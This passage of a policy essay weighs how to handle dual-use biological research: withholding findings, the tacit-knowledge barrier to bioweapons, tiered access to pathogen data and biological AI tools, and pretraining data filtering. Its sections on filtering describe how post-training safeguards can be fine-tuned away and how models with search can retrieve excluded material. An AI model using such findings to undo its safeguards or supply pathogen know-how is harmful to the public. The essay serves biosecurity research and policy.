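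The disagreement is partly about what a warning can achieve. Governments seldom spend money on a danger they have not heard of, and scientists cannot avoid a line of research unless someone tells them why they should. In December 2024, a group of scientists publicly warned against building mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life. Some of them explained in Think Global Health that the warning came at least a decade before anyone could make such bacteria, and that the group included people who had spent years working towards the technology. A private warning would not have reached other researchers working towards it.

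A warning can also leave out the instructions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much AI models help people with little biological training, acknowledges that it may itself be an attention hazard. It reports overall results, on the grounds that policymakers need early evidence, but omits operational detail. This reduces the data hazard but leaves some attention hazard. Whether this is worthwhile depends again on a probability that nobody knows.

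Creating a danger in order to warn about it is harder to justify. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* rejects this defence of the laboratory reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The same reasoning could justify creating almost any new pandemic risk to show that it is possible.

### Can anyone foresee the hazard?

A rule for withholding findings is of little use if scientists recognise a dangerous result only after they have it. The US advisory board's definition of research of concern depended on what someone could "reasonably" anticipate. Imperiale and Casadevall, looking back on their time on the board, concluded that most scientists, reviewers and editors could not make this judgement.

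Institutions have been slow to set policies for handling risky findings. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* notes that reviewers often notice concerns only at publication, when ideally they would catch them earlier, and that only a minority of life-science journals have written policies for assessing them. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found in 2025 that institutions still lacked clear guidance. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) offers them a toolkit for deciding what to disclose.

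Esvelt proposes that experts from several fields review the riskiest plans in confidence before anyone does the experiment. Scientists tend to hide their plans from rivals who might beat them to a result, and therefore miss advice that might have led to a safer design. Esvelt's group consulted outside experts before describing a way to spread engineered genes through wild populations. The experts thought the method would be hard to misuse, because it works slowly and others can detect and reverse it. The group then published and called for laboratory safeguards, which shows that early review can increase openness as well as reduce it.

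Informal conversation sometimes also alerts researchers to dangers. Crawford and colleagues describe a graduate student who told other students in 1972 about a genetic experiment her laboratory was considering. A scientist then warned her supervisor about a danger that the laboratory had not fully thought through.

Early review works best when the danger is apparent from the research plan, as it was in the H5N1 grant applications. The mousepox result came out of pest control research, and the team had not been looking for it, although some scientists thought it predictable. Unexpected results like this will still reach journals, when there are fewer options and part of the finding may already be public.

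### When withholding misleads defenders

Withholding can also leave defenders with a false picture of the threat. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to stop. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the finding without the toxin's genetic sequence and promised to keep the sequence confidential until an antidote existed. Imperiale and Casadevall write that withholding the sequence was a responsible response to the apparent threat but also prevented other scientists from checking whether the threat was real.

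The danger turned out to be much smaller than it had seemed. When other laboratories received samples of the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. Paul Keim, who had defended the redaction of the H5N1 papers, wrote in 2016 that it was also "an ethical imperative to enable others to counter potential harm with good".

Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA face a similar problem. One expert complained to 80,000 Hours that the US government relies on these companies to stop suspicious orders but tells them about only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. The expert said this was probably the strongest argument against how the field handles information hazards.

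Supporters of withholding can reply that they do not aim to keep information from defenders, as happened in both cases. The error about the toxin came to light because other laboratories received samples, which did not require publishing the sequence online. Such sharing only helps if it happens quickly and reaches enough people. The journal would release the sequence only once an antidote existed, which kept it from most of the groups that might have developed one.

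## The case that published information is not the main barrier

The argument for withholding depends on the chance that someone could turn a published finding into a weapon. Some scholars who study weapons programmes think that chance is very small for almost any paper, because a lack of skill, teamwork and organisation holds attackers back far more than a lack of information. The best known are Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the biodefence programme at George Mason University, and Kathleen Vogel, a chemist by training who studies how intelligence analysts judge weapons threats. Together they interviewed scientists, technicians and managers for an oral history of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes.

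In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and rarely produces the expected results, however much a government spends. She thinks most assessments are wrong because analysts borrow a model from nuclear weapons and conclude that biological weapons must be easy to make, since they require no scarce material like enriched uranium. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Vogel urges American analysts to study the people and politics behind a suspected programme as well as the technical data.

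### What written accounts leave out

A document can hold only what its authors put into words. Scientists often adjust a procedure as they go without recording the change, and some do not realise that one of their habits makes the experiment work. This tacit knowledge usually passes between people who work side by side. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also describes communal knowledge, which a team shares but no single member has in full. For example, the cooks in a restaurant may together make a dish that none of them could make alone.

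Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley illustrated the point with a story from physics in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of sapphire quality that Western colleagues suspected them of inventing the numbers. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the scientists demonstrated the technique at a British laboratory, but the group there still needed about a year of practice to match his results.

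Her main example from weapons work is a transfer between two Soviet institutes. One had developed an anthrax weapon and sent the other a sample and 400 pages of documentation so that it could begin production. The second institute tried for two years and failed. It then brought in the weapon's developers, and even with their help the work took three more years. The resulting weapon differed from the original because the team had to adapt the process to a new place.

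A journal article is much shorter than 400 pages. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book with its author's reply, Philip Egert points out that one of the disputed H5N1 studies took ten years to prepare and four to carry out. The article in *Science* was eight pages long.

These cases show that documents alone are not enough, but they don't show that documents are useless. The second institute had both the papers and their authors in the years when it finally succeeded, and nobody knows how long it would have taken without the papers. Written information may still save time for a reader who already has most of the skills.

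### Skills that fade and secrets that slow learning

Know-how also disappears if people stop using it. Alex Spelling, another of the reviewers, retells an example from the American nuclear programme. Many specialists retired after the Cold War, and in the early 2000s the government had trouble reproducing a foam material it had previously made for its Trident missile warheads. A weapons team that breaks up, moves or pauses its work can lose know-how in the same way.

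Secrecy makes learning harder still. A programme that fears discovery divides its work so that each person knows little about the rest. Someone who is stuck may never find out that a colleague elsewhere has solved the problem. Leaders also tend to appoint people they trust over people who know the subject. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the podcast that a dentist once ran one of the facilities in South Africa's programme. Incompetent managers then have a reason to add secrecy, because it hides their failures.

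Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, an article that preceded the book, concludes that such organisational problems hurt covert programmes most. She therefore values the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, more highly than many analysts do. Critics complain that the treaty, which has no inspectors, merely drove programmes underground, but in her view this made them worse at science.

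### The Soviet and Iraqi programmes

The Soviet Union had far more money, staff and scientific experience than Iraq, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds similar failures of management in both.

Soviet leaders interfered with the science from the start. Under Stalin, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko led a campaign that removed many competent biologists, and later the KGB and the Communist Party kept representatives in every facility. Rigid planning and fear of punishment led some staff to fake results. Staff at new institutes also learned slowly. Vector, founded in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists from Novosibirsk, but they needed about five years, and training from specialists at another facility, to learn weapons work.

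The programme still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and large amounts of smallpox and plague. But by the 1960s it had achieved only about as much as the American programme, despite starting 20 years earlier. In its last two decades, it failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered organisms, although the government had greatly expanded it.

Iraq's biological weapons program began with some capable scientists, but the regime replaced many of them with loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Others, such as a cancer specialist, had expertise that did not fit the work. Violence, secrecy and repeated interruptions also hindered the program, and by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition Iraq never produced a working weapon.

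Foreign information helped these states only as far as their own people could use it. Her clearest examples are nuclear. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American bomb, but Soviet physicists had to redo much of the calculation and laboratory work to check them. Investigators later found that uranium enrichment equipment Iraq had bought was still in its crates because nobody knew how to use it. She makes the same argument about scientific journals, whose methods sections give readers only part of what they need to repeat the work.

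Her reviewers accepted most of this history but questioned what it proves. The political scientist Jacques Hymans asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was so badly organised. He suggested that its great size may have protected scientists from Moscow, while Iraqi scientists had no such protection from Saddam Hussein. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that some Soviet directors had managed to work around the system. She added that freedom from political control was not enough, because South Africa's programme had it and the director used it to enrich himself.

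Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, made the more damaging point that the Soviet programme was so badly run that its failure is weak evidence about whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons. More generally, the history does not show how much of the failure was due to the difficulty of the biology and how much to the incompetence of the people attempting it, and a future group might be better managed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that secrecy itself pushes a group towards bad management.

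The American programme offers a partial check, since it recruited from leading universities and ended before the treaty banned such work. Its veterans told her they needed about two decades to understand the organisms well enough to use them as weapons. But the programme was also poorly coordinated and a low political priority, so even this case does not separate the difficulty of the biology from organisational problems.

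Much of the evidence consists of people's memories. The Arms Control Association notes that outsiders knew very little about Soviet work between 1972 and 1989, when the first scientist involved defected. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews showed that a quick expert opinion can be unreliable. She asked a Russian weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. After she had him talk through what they would need at each stage, he concluded that it was "not that simple". Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way, though her questions may have led them to do so.

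### Watching people and institutions instead of papers

If papers supply little of what a weapons programme lacks, censoring them adds little security. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes restrictions on publication, arguing that they hinder public health work and feed suspicion that the United States is using the withheld results for weapons. She would keep export controls and other limits on materials, but give more attention to the people and organisations that could use those materials.

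Her proposals follow from how teams learn. She wants the Biological Weapons Convention to have formal inspections. Inspectors might not catch a hidden programme, but the expectation of a visit could force it to stop or move. It might lose skills each time. She also suggests creating distrust among a programme's staff. Spelling doubted that governments could easily carry out such measures or tell whether they had worked.

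The same reasoning changed Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of a well-known American policy. After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not go to Iran or North Korea. She at first thought this sensible, but her interviews persuaded her that it was risky at institutes where whole teams held the know-how, because the money kept those teams together and their skills fresh.

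She also wants people with hands-on experience to help judge threats. In the H5N1 dispute, she says, the NSABB's first review missed important details that later came out at a World Health Organization meeting of flu researchers. In 2015, the American delegation submitted a paper to a meeting of the treaty's members, urging governments to consider tacit knowledge when they assess new technologies.

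Finally, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks governments should stop saying publicly that biological weapons are easy to make. An abstract in Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation* calls current biodefence efforts "more persuasive than dissuasive". Montgomery asked why anyone should discourage enemies from wasting their time on weapons that will not work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that something unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another. Her answer is reasonable, but it implies that the barriers she describes could fall.

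### SecureBio's reply

In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. They object that the phrase covers everything from simple manual skills to the judgement of a senior scientist, and that treating all of this as one obstacle makes it look larger than it is.

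Critics of this view accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, usually with a mentor, and is a real barrier for beginners. But they argue that foundational skills are a smaller barrier, because training is widely available, beginners can become competent within weeks, and many procedures tolerate some mistakes. They believe the least demanding kinds of misuse require only these skills. If so, attackers' inexperience would be a weak defence, because they could get the experience.

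Proponents mainly cite how many people learn laboratory work. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Amateurs also work in community laboratories and at home.

This is good evidence that the skills are common and teachable. It is less clear what this shows about someone working alone and in secret, since most of these students had teachers, equipped laboratories and colleagues to ask for help. The number of biology graduates also cannot establish the more important claim, that foundational skills are enough to cause serious harm. For that, the essay relies on its authors' judgement, which draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

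### Where the two sides differ

Both sides agree that expertise matters and that some of it is hard to acquire. They disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied four governments and one wealthy cult, Aum Shinrikyo, while Jia and colleagues are concerned with individuals who have never worked in a laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that a group with no expertise might find the task impossible, that civilian biologists would start much further ahead but might still need years, and that former weapons scientists would have the easiest time.

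Her ranking implies that the skill barrier protects least against trained scientists. They are also the readers a new finding could help most, because they already have the skills to apply it.

The two sides also set different thresholds for harm. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a weapon as working only if it can cause mass casualties. She left out the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon that spread salmonella in 1984, because she regarded their attack as local contamination. The anthrax letters of 2001 would probably fall below her threshold too. Jia and colleagues write more broadly about people who want to use biology to cause harm. A small attack could therefore be possible for people who could never build an arsenal. But supporters of withholding mostly fear catastrophes, so evidence that small attacks are feasible does little to support their case.

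Hymans questioned whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's threshold is the right one even for large attacks. Armies want weapons that hit a chosen target, act predictably and spare their own troops. An attacker who only wants to kill many people can do without those qualities, so the military's disappointment with its weapons may be a poor guide to the danger. He pointed to the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk, which he thought might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident involving an unfinished product, and that an organism alone is not a weapon. Her reply addresses what counts as a weapon, but not Hymans's worry about how much harm an unfinished product could do.

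The last disagreement is about how quickly know-how is moving into documents and machines. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that new tools, including AI, do not remove the knowledge barrier, because they create problems that take new expertise to solve (George Mason University, 2024). She compared the alarm about AI to that about the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which scientists were still learning to use ten years later. She did not rule out that AI could one day help someone make a weapon, but she wanted analysts to estimate how much a particular tool would help a particular user.

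Jia and colleagues leave AI to a later essay, but they note that some tacit knowledge is expert advice that nobody has written down or that is hard to find. An AI model could supply such advice without a mentor present. In early 2024, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could capture a scientist's sense of whether an experiment was going well. The following year, o3 matched top virologists at solving laboratory problems. That result weakens her argument about expert advice more than her argument about manual skill or teamwork, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. Trials in which beginners attempt real laboratory tasks with and without AI directly test whether AI helps them do that work.

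## The case for controlled access to data and AI training material

Supporters of controlled access would keep most biology open and share a small part of it only with vetted users. They can accept much of the sceptics' argument about skill, because ordinary papers can stay public if a lack of know-how stops most attackers. But a large dataset or a trained AI model can do part of an expert's work for the user, so supporters would restrict those first. Their proposals would also create a system for passing restricted details to the scientists who need them, which was missing during the H5N1 dispute.

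### Repositories that check their users

Smith and Sandbrink proposed a form of controlled access in 2022. A journal would publish the article openly, and a repository would release the riskier data, code or protocols only to approved users. Peer reviewers would see the restricted files, and the repository would set conditions for later users according to the risk. It would also publish a description of the files that other scientists could find and cite. Researchers would still get credit for material that few people could open, and at least some of their colleagues could check it.

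Controlled access is modelled on medical databases such as OpenSAFELY, a British project that lets researchers analyse patient records while keeping them confidential. Some databases offer "code only" access, where the custodian runs a researcher's program on the data and returns the results without showing the researcher the records. Pathogen databases have fewer requirements. When Smith and Sandbrink wrote, GISAID, a leading platform for sharing influenza and coronavirus sequences, required users to accept an agreement that did not cover the purpose of their research.

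For software, they suggest an application programming interface (API), which lets people use a program without getting a copy of it. The owner can then limit what people do with it. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 this way, admitting few users at first while it assessed the risks.

Smith and Sandbrink raise the main difficulties themselves. Controls may hinder research and still fail to stop misuse. Critics have called dbGaP, an American database of human genetic data, needlessly hard to use. A repository that judges applicants by their institution's track record may shut out good scientists at little-known institutions. A researcher with sloppy or invented data could also claim a security risk to avoid showing it, so someone would have to inspect any data withheld from the public.

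### Five Biosecurity Data Levels

The most detailed proposal for controlling access to data grew out of the 50th anniversary, in 2025, of the Asilomar conference, where geneticists had discussed how to work safely with recombinant DNA. More than 100 researchers then endorsed an appeal to prevent the use of AI for bioweapons, which called for a system of controls on access to data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) turned that call into a proposal in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February. According to the abstract in *Science*, the researchers endorsed the earlier appeal, although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that they had endorsed the proposal itself. Their support therefore covers the principle of controlling data but not the details of the proposal.

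*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning for controlling data. Most of the rules by which biology works are unknown, so AI models have to learn them from data. Computing power and code are widely available, but good biological data take money and expertise to produce. The paper therefore identifies data as one of the best places to intervene. Under its plan, restricting new pathogen data would serve partly the same purpose as restricting enriched uranium does in nuclear controls.

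The plan sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from the data. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers do not correspond.

| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open to all |
| BDL-1 | Data that could teach a model general patterns in viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloading |
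| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on what makes viruses that infect people more dangerous | Approval of the intended use, with work done in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on virus variants more dangerous than the natural forms, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

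Users at each level must also satisfy the controls for the levels below it. The authors give only short labels for the checks on users and leave the details to whoever writes the rules.

The secure environments at the upper levels would work like code-only access to patient records. A scientist would submit a program to run on the data, and a reviewer would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such environments, but training a large AI model would take far more computing power than most of these environments have. The proposal would also bar users from taking away a model trained on the most hazardous data, since a model can retain much of what it learned.

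Some of the other safeguards need more work. Hidden marks in a dataset could help trace a leak, but they are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour would raise false alarms, because nobody yet has a good record of normal behaviour for comparison.

### Who would classify the data

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules stating which virus families, kinds of data and quantities belong at each level. The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal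 decisions to an independent body.

These arrangements respond to complaints about existing oversight. NIH has often overseen research that it also funds, and has left much of that oversight to the institutions doing the work. The committees that control its human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and their refusals are difficult or impossible to appeal. Unlike the old rules on dual-use research of concern, the proposed rules would also bind private companies. If Congress did not act, NIH could issue a first version for the researchers it funds.

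The authors also want rules that leave little to personal judgement. They criticise the old policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated". Yet their definitions of the four restricted levels use the same phrase for what an AI system could learn. They describe the levels as preliminary and expect the Board to replace such wording with objective criteria. Until it does, a scientist classifying a dataset would face much the same problem as under the old rules.

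The plan would apply only to new data. Axios quotes Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the authors, as saying that legitimate researchers should have access, but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". Data already posted would stay online, so the restrictions would have little effect at first and more as new datasets became better than the old ones. They would also have little effect if other countries did not adopt them, because a dataset published in one country is available everywhere. The authors accept that the system can work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories joins.

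### Access to the finished tools

Data controls come too late for a model already trained on the data. Carter and Butchello (2026) therefore deal with access to the tools themselves in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation. They drew up the framework after interviewing tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts and discussing a draft at a workshop.

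One proposal divides AI tools into four levels of risk. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact would normally be at the lowest level and open to everyone. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments would be at the highest.

The checks also depend on how much of the tool a user gets. Someone who downloads a complete model can alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. If the user has access only through an API, the developer keeps control of the model and can see unusual activity. For tools above the lowest risk level, NTI therefore asks no more of API users than it does of people downloading a tool one level less risky.

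To get a complete copy of a low-risk tool, a user would need a working email address or phone number and a connection to a suitable institution or group. For a medium-risk tool, the developer would check the user's identity more thoroughly, perhaps by video call, and look for evidence of scientific work and a reason for wanting the tool. For the highest-risk tools, the user would need a specific project, which the developer could confirm through grant documents or a colleague. Companies that sell synthetic DNA make similar checks on their customers, and for risky orders they often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

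Some developers already control access for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the full model.

Carter and Butchello argue that hosting a tool can make it available to more scientists, because many lack the computers or skill to run a downloaded copy. This partly answers the complaint that restrictions hurt poorer countries. But checks on users could bring the problem back, because measures of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions. Several of the experts interviewed wanted flexible criteria for everyone else. One pointed out that some scientists might not want to give their names, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Foreign users might also distrust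 a platform run by the US government.

Controlled access is also hard to fund and may hurt scientists' careers. It requires computers, lawyers and the staff who check applicants, which academic groups can seldom afford. Many journals and funders also require open data and tools, so a scientist who restricts access may have fewer places to publish. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who serves on committees that decide academic promotions, writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that these committees have only recently learned to reward open software. Most would give no similar credit for a tool released under restrictions. NTI asks funders to pay for hosting, which would help with the cost but not with promotion.

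Interest in tiered access is nevertheless growing. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Owens (2026) reported that an August 2026 RAND report recommended protecting sensitive biological tools and datasets. The RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra, noted that drug companies already keep much of their data private and was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities. Owens also reported that Anthropic did not offer protein design and other biological research abilities for general use in its most capable model.

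A tool restricted to trusted users still needs testing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that AI companies' risk evaluations focus on ordinary public releases and cover trusted access programmes less consistently. If such a programme gives its users abilities that the public does not get, a mistake in vetting one of them could matter more than a mistake about an ordinary customer.

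### Would the tiers have slowed the COVID-19 response?

Turner admires both proposals, but in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) he asks how the data levels would have worked in early 2020, when scientists around the world began using the newly shared coronavirus genome. He thinks much of the early laboratory research on the virus's behaviour would have belonged at BDL-3 or even BDL-4. Vaccine developers were already using such results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

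The genome would probably have been at BDL-1, which covers the genetic sequences of many viruses, including those that infect people. Posting it on an open website would then have broken the rules, unless the Board had set a minimum quantity that exempted a single genome. The checks at that level are light, but even light checks can cause delays, as with the GenBank submission that stalled in December 2019.

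Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate the problem and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". Turner replies that this exception would be hardest to apply when it mattered most. In the first days of January 2020, nobody knew how significant the outbreak was, and the panel of experts that would have had to decide might not have met yet. He concludes that any exception must work quickly, without long deliberation.

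This is a thought experiment, and nobody can say how many days of delay the tiers would have caused. The delay would have been short for a vaccine company that already had approval to use restricted data, and longer for a laboratory applying for the first time, as the Thai scientists might have been. Even a week's wait would have been long compared with the few days Moderna needed to finalize its vaccine's sequence.

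Reversing the default would reduce the risk of delaying the response to an outbreak. Data on a newly discovered outbreak could stay open until the Board decided to restrict it, so a slow decision would delay only the restriction. This default would suit the genome of a virus that is already spreading better than it would suit BDL-4 data, which covers more dangerous laboratory variants.

### Can anyone pick out the dangerous data?

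The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) raises the more basic objection that researchers usually cannot tell which training data lead an AI model to a particular prediction. The report concludes that nobody can identify in advance a few data points whose removal would prevent dangerous predictions but preserve useful ones. For example, a model may learn from the same data how a virus could become more harmful and how to ensure that a virus used in a vaccine is harmless. The main alternative is to exclude large amounts of data, which the report considers impractical and more likely to hinder research. It recommends that the government fund more public, high-quality biological data for AI.

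The data levels avoid part of this objection. They restrict whole categories, so nobody has to find the individual harmful records, and approved scientists could still train models on everything. But the National Academies doubt that existing systems for sensitive data suit this purpose. They describe All of Us, an NIH programme that holds Americans' health and genetic data and had agreements with 1,038 institutions by December 2024. Its users take a course, pass an examination and then work inside the programme's own computing system, where they can build an AI model but cannot take it out. A similar rule for pathogen data would protect the data but prevent scientists from sharing the resulting model.

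Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels also depend on the assumption that a model needs data on a subject to become good at it. If models could work out the behaviour of dangerous viruses from unrestricted data, the levels would have to change. Developers can test this assumption by leaving data out of training. These experiments can also show how much useful ability is lost along with the dangerous kind.

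### Filtering what an AI model learns

Developers first train an AI model on a very large body of data, a stage called pretraining. In pretraining data filtering, they remove chosen material before this stage in the hope that the model never learns it. The makers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out many viral proteins or genomes, and the models did worse on tests involving viruses. Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data to exclude and have to make their best guess.

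Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it and block requests, but it loses that control when it releases the weights. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining tend to suppress knowledge without removing it, and users can often undo them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering would hold up better in language models, which learn from text, in their paper *Deep Ignorance*. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on filtered versions, using 550 billion tokens (words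 or pieces of words) for each.

The filter first searched for terms common in writing on dual-use biology. Most documents contained too few to be flagged. The strict version removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part. A milder version ran a second program on the flagged documents in the final part, kept those it classified as acceptable, and removed only 4.96% of all documents in that part. Nearly half of what the strict version removed from the final part was therefore probably harmless, which illustrates the National Academies' point about broad exclusions. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

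To measure what the models had failed to learn, the researchers used a public set of questions related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test that did not show the options together. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model.

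The filter did not noticeably reduce general ability, which the researchers measured with questions on 53 subjects outside the filtered area and with tests of common sense and reading comprehension. They caution that removing so much text could still change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

The researchers then retrained the models on text about the missing subjects. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps, each a round of small adjustments to the model. The filtering held for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge. The researchers also tried teaching the filtered models false biology, but found no convincing benefit.

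The models were small and weaker than other open models of the same size, and a larger model might fill more of the gaps by reasoning. The study also tested only knowledge of facts. Other researchers have found that filtering out offensive text does not reliably stop a model from producing it, perhaps because a general tendency to be offensive does not depend on particular facts.

### A test on protein models

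Specialised biological models are closer to what the Biosecurity Data Levels are meant to control. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people, which made up 0.11%.

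Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models. One task was to predict how a change in a protein affects what it does. Models trained on unfiltered data improved at this from the smallest size to the largest. Models trained without viral proteins gained only about 36% of that improvement for viral proteins (plausibly anywhere from 13% to 60%), but 99% for other proteins.

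These results weaken the National Academies' claim that broad exclusions would hinder research, at least for research unrelated to viruses. They do not resolve the harder case of vaccine designers, who need a model that can analyze viral proteins. The filter removes that ability along with any dangerous one.

The results also support keeping restrictions narrow. In the second-largest models, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but reduced performance on viral sequences only about 1.6 times as much. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, the loss stayed largely within those families. This suggests that the models could not easily make up for missing data with data on other viruses, an assumption on which the data levels depend.

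However, a single family of viruses accounted for most of the average loss. In the largest model, it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had harmed predictions about changes to proteins. The average may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on the viruses that most worry biosecurity specialists. The researchers also trained each model only once, and they measured skill with proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

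AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the protection from filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable". Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely release a model to everyone, and this finding weakens that argument. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. But they note that most of the data relevant to protein models is already public, so rules that cover only new data would come too late for much of it.

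### Papers that a filter leaves online

Filtering training data changes only what a model learns. The developer deletes a copy of a paper from the data, but the original stays on the journal's website. Filtering therefore harms science much less than redaction does, because no researcher loses access to anything. However, it does nothing to stop a person who reads the literature directly.

Many AI models can now search the web, so they can find papers that their developers kept out of training. To test how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave models the passage containing each answer. Models trained on filtered data did well because they could use the passages, even though they had not learned the facts. A second safeguard, added after pretraining, made the models worse at using such passages and worked well when combined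 with filtering, but no defence in the study withstood every attack.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model with a search tool adds little danger, because its user could have run the same search. This argument from counterfactual availability is persuasive when the user knows what to look for and can understand the result, but weaker when the user is a beginner. A model can choose among thousands of papers, combine what they contain and explain it in plain language, and search engines did none of this when the literature first went online.

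Filtering should therefore work best for information that is hard to find by searching, including new data that a repository releases only to users it has checked. O'Brien and colleagues describe how a company that runs its own model could filter dual-use material out of the training data and store it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for a trusted user. A vaccine researcher would then get full answers that an anonymous customer would not. But the company would also have to stop the model from finding the same material on the web for anonymous customers, and blocking access to a published paper is much harder than keeping a private database closed.

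## Evidence that attackers have used published sources

Each position on open literature depends partly on a claim about attackers, and only a few cases can be used to test those claims. The best documented are al-Qaeda's programme of 1999 to 2001, the weapons work of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the anthrax letters of 2001. Investigators usually learned far more about what the people involved did than about what they read.

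### Al-Qaeda's programme

Most of what outsiders know about al-Qaeda leaders' reading comes from two computers that the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought by chance in Kabul after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, head of al-Qaeda's military committee. René Pita, a Spanish chemical defence specialist, and the terrorism scholar Rohan Gunaratna describe the files in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The files included plans for a chemical and biological weapons programme, code-named "Yogurt", with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. The programme began in May 1999, after Atif and al-Qaeda's second in command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had read Western biomedical books and other works on such weapons.

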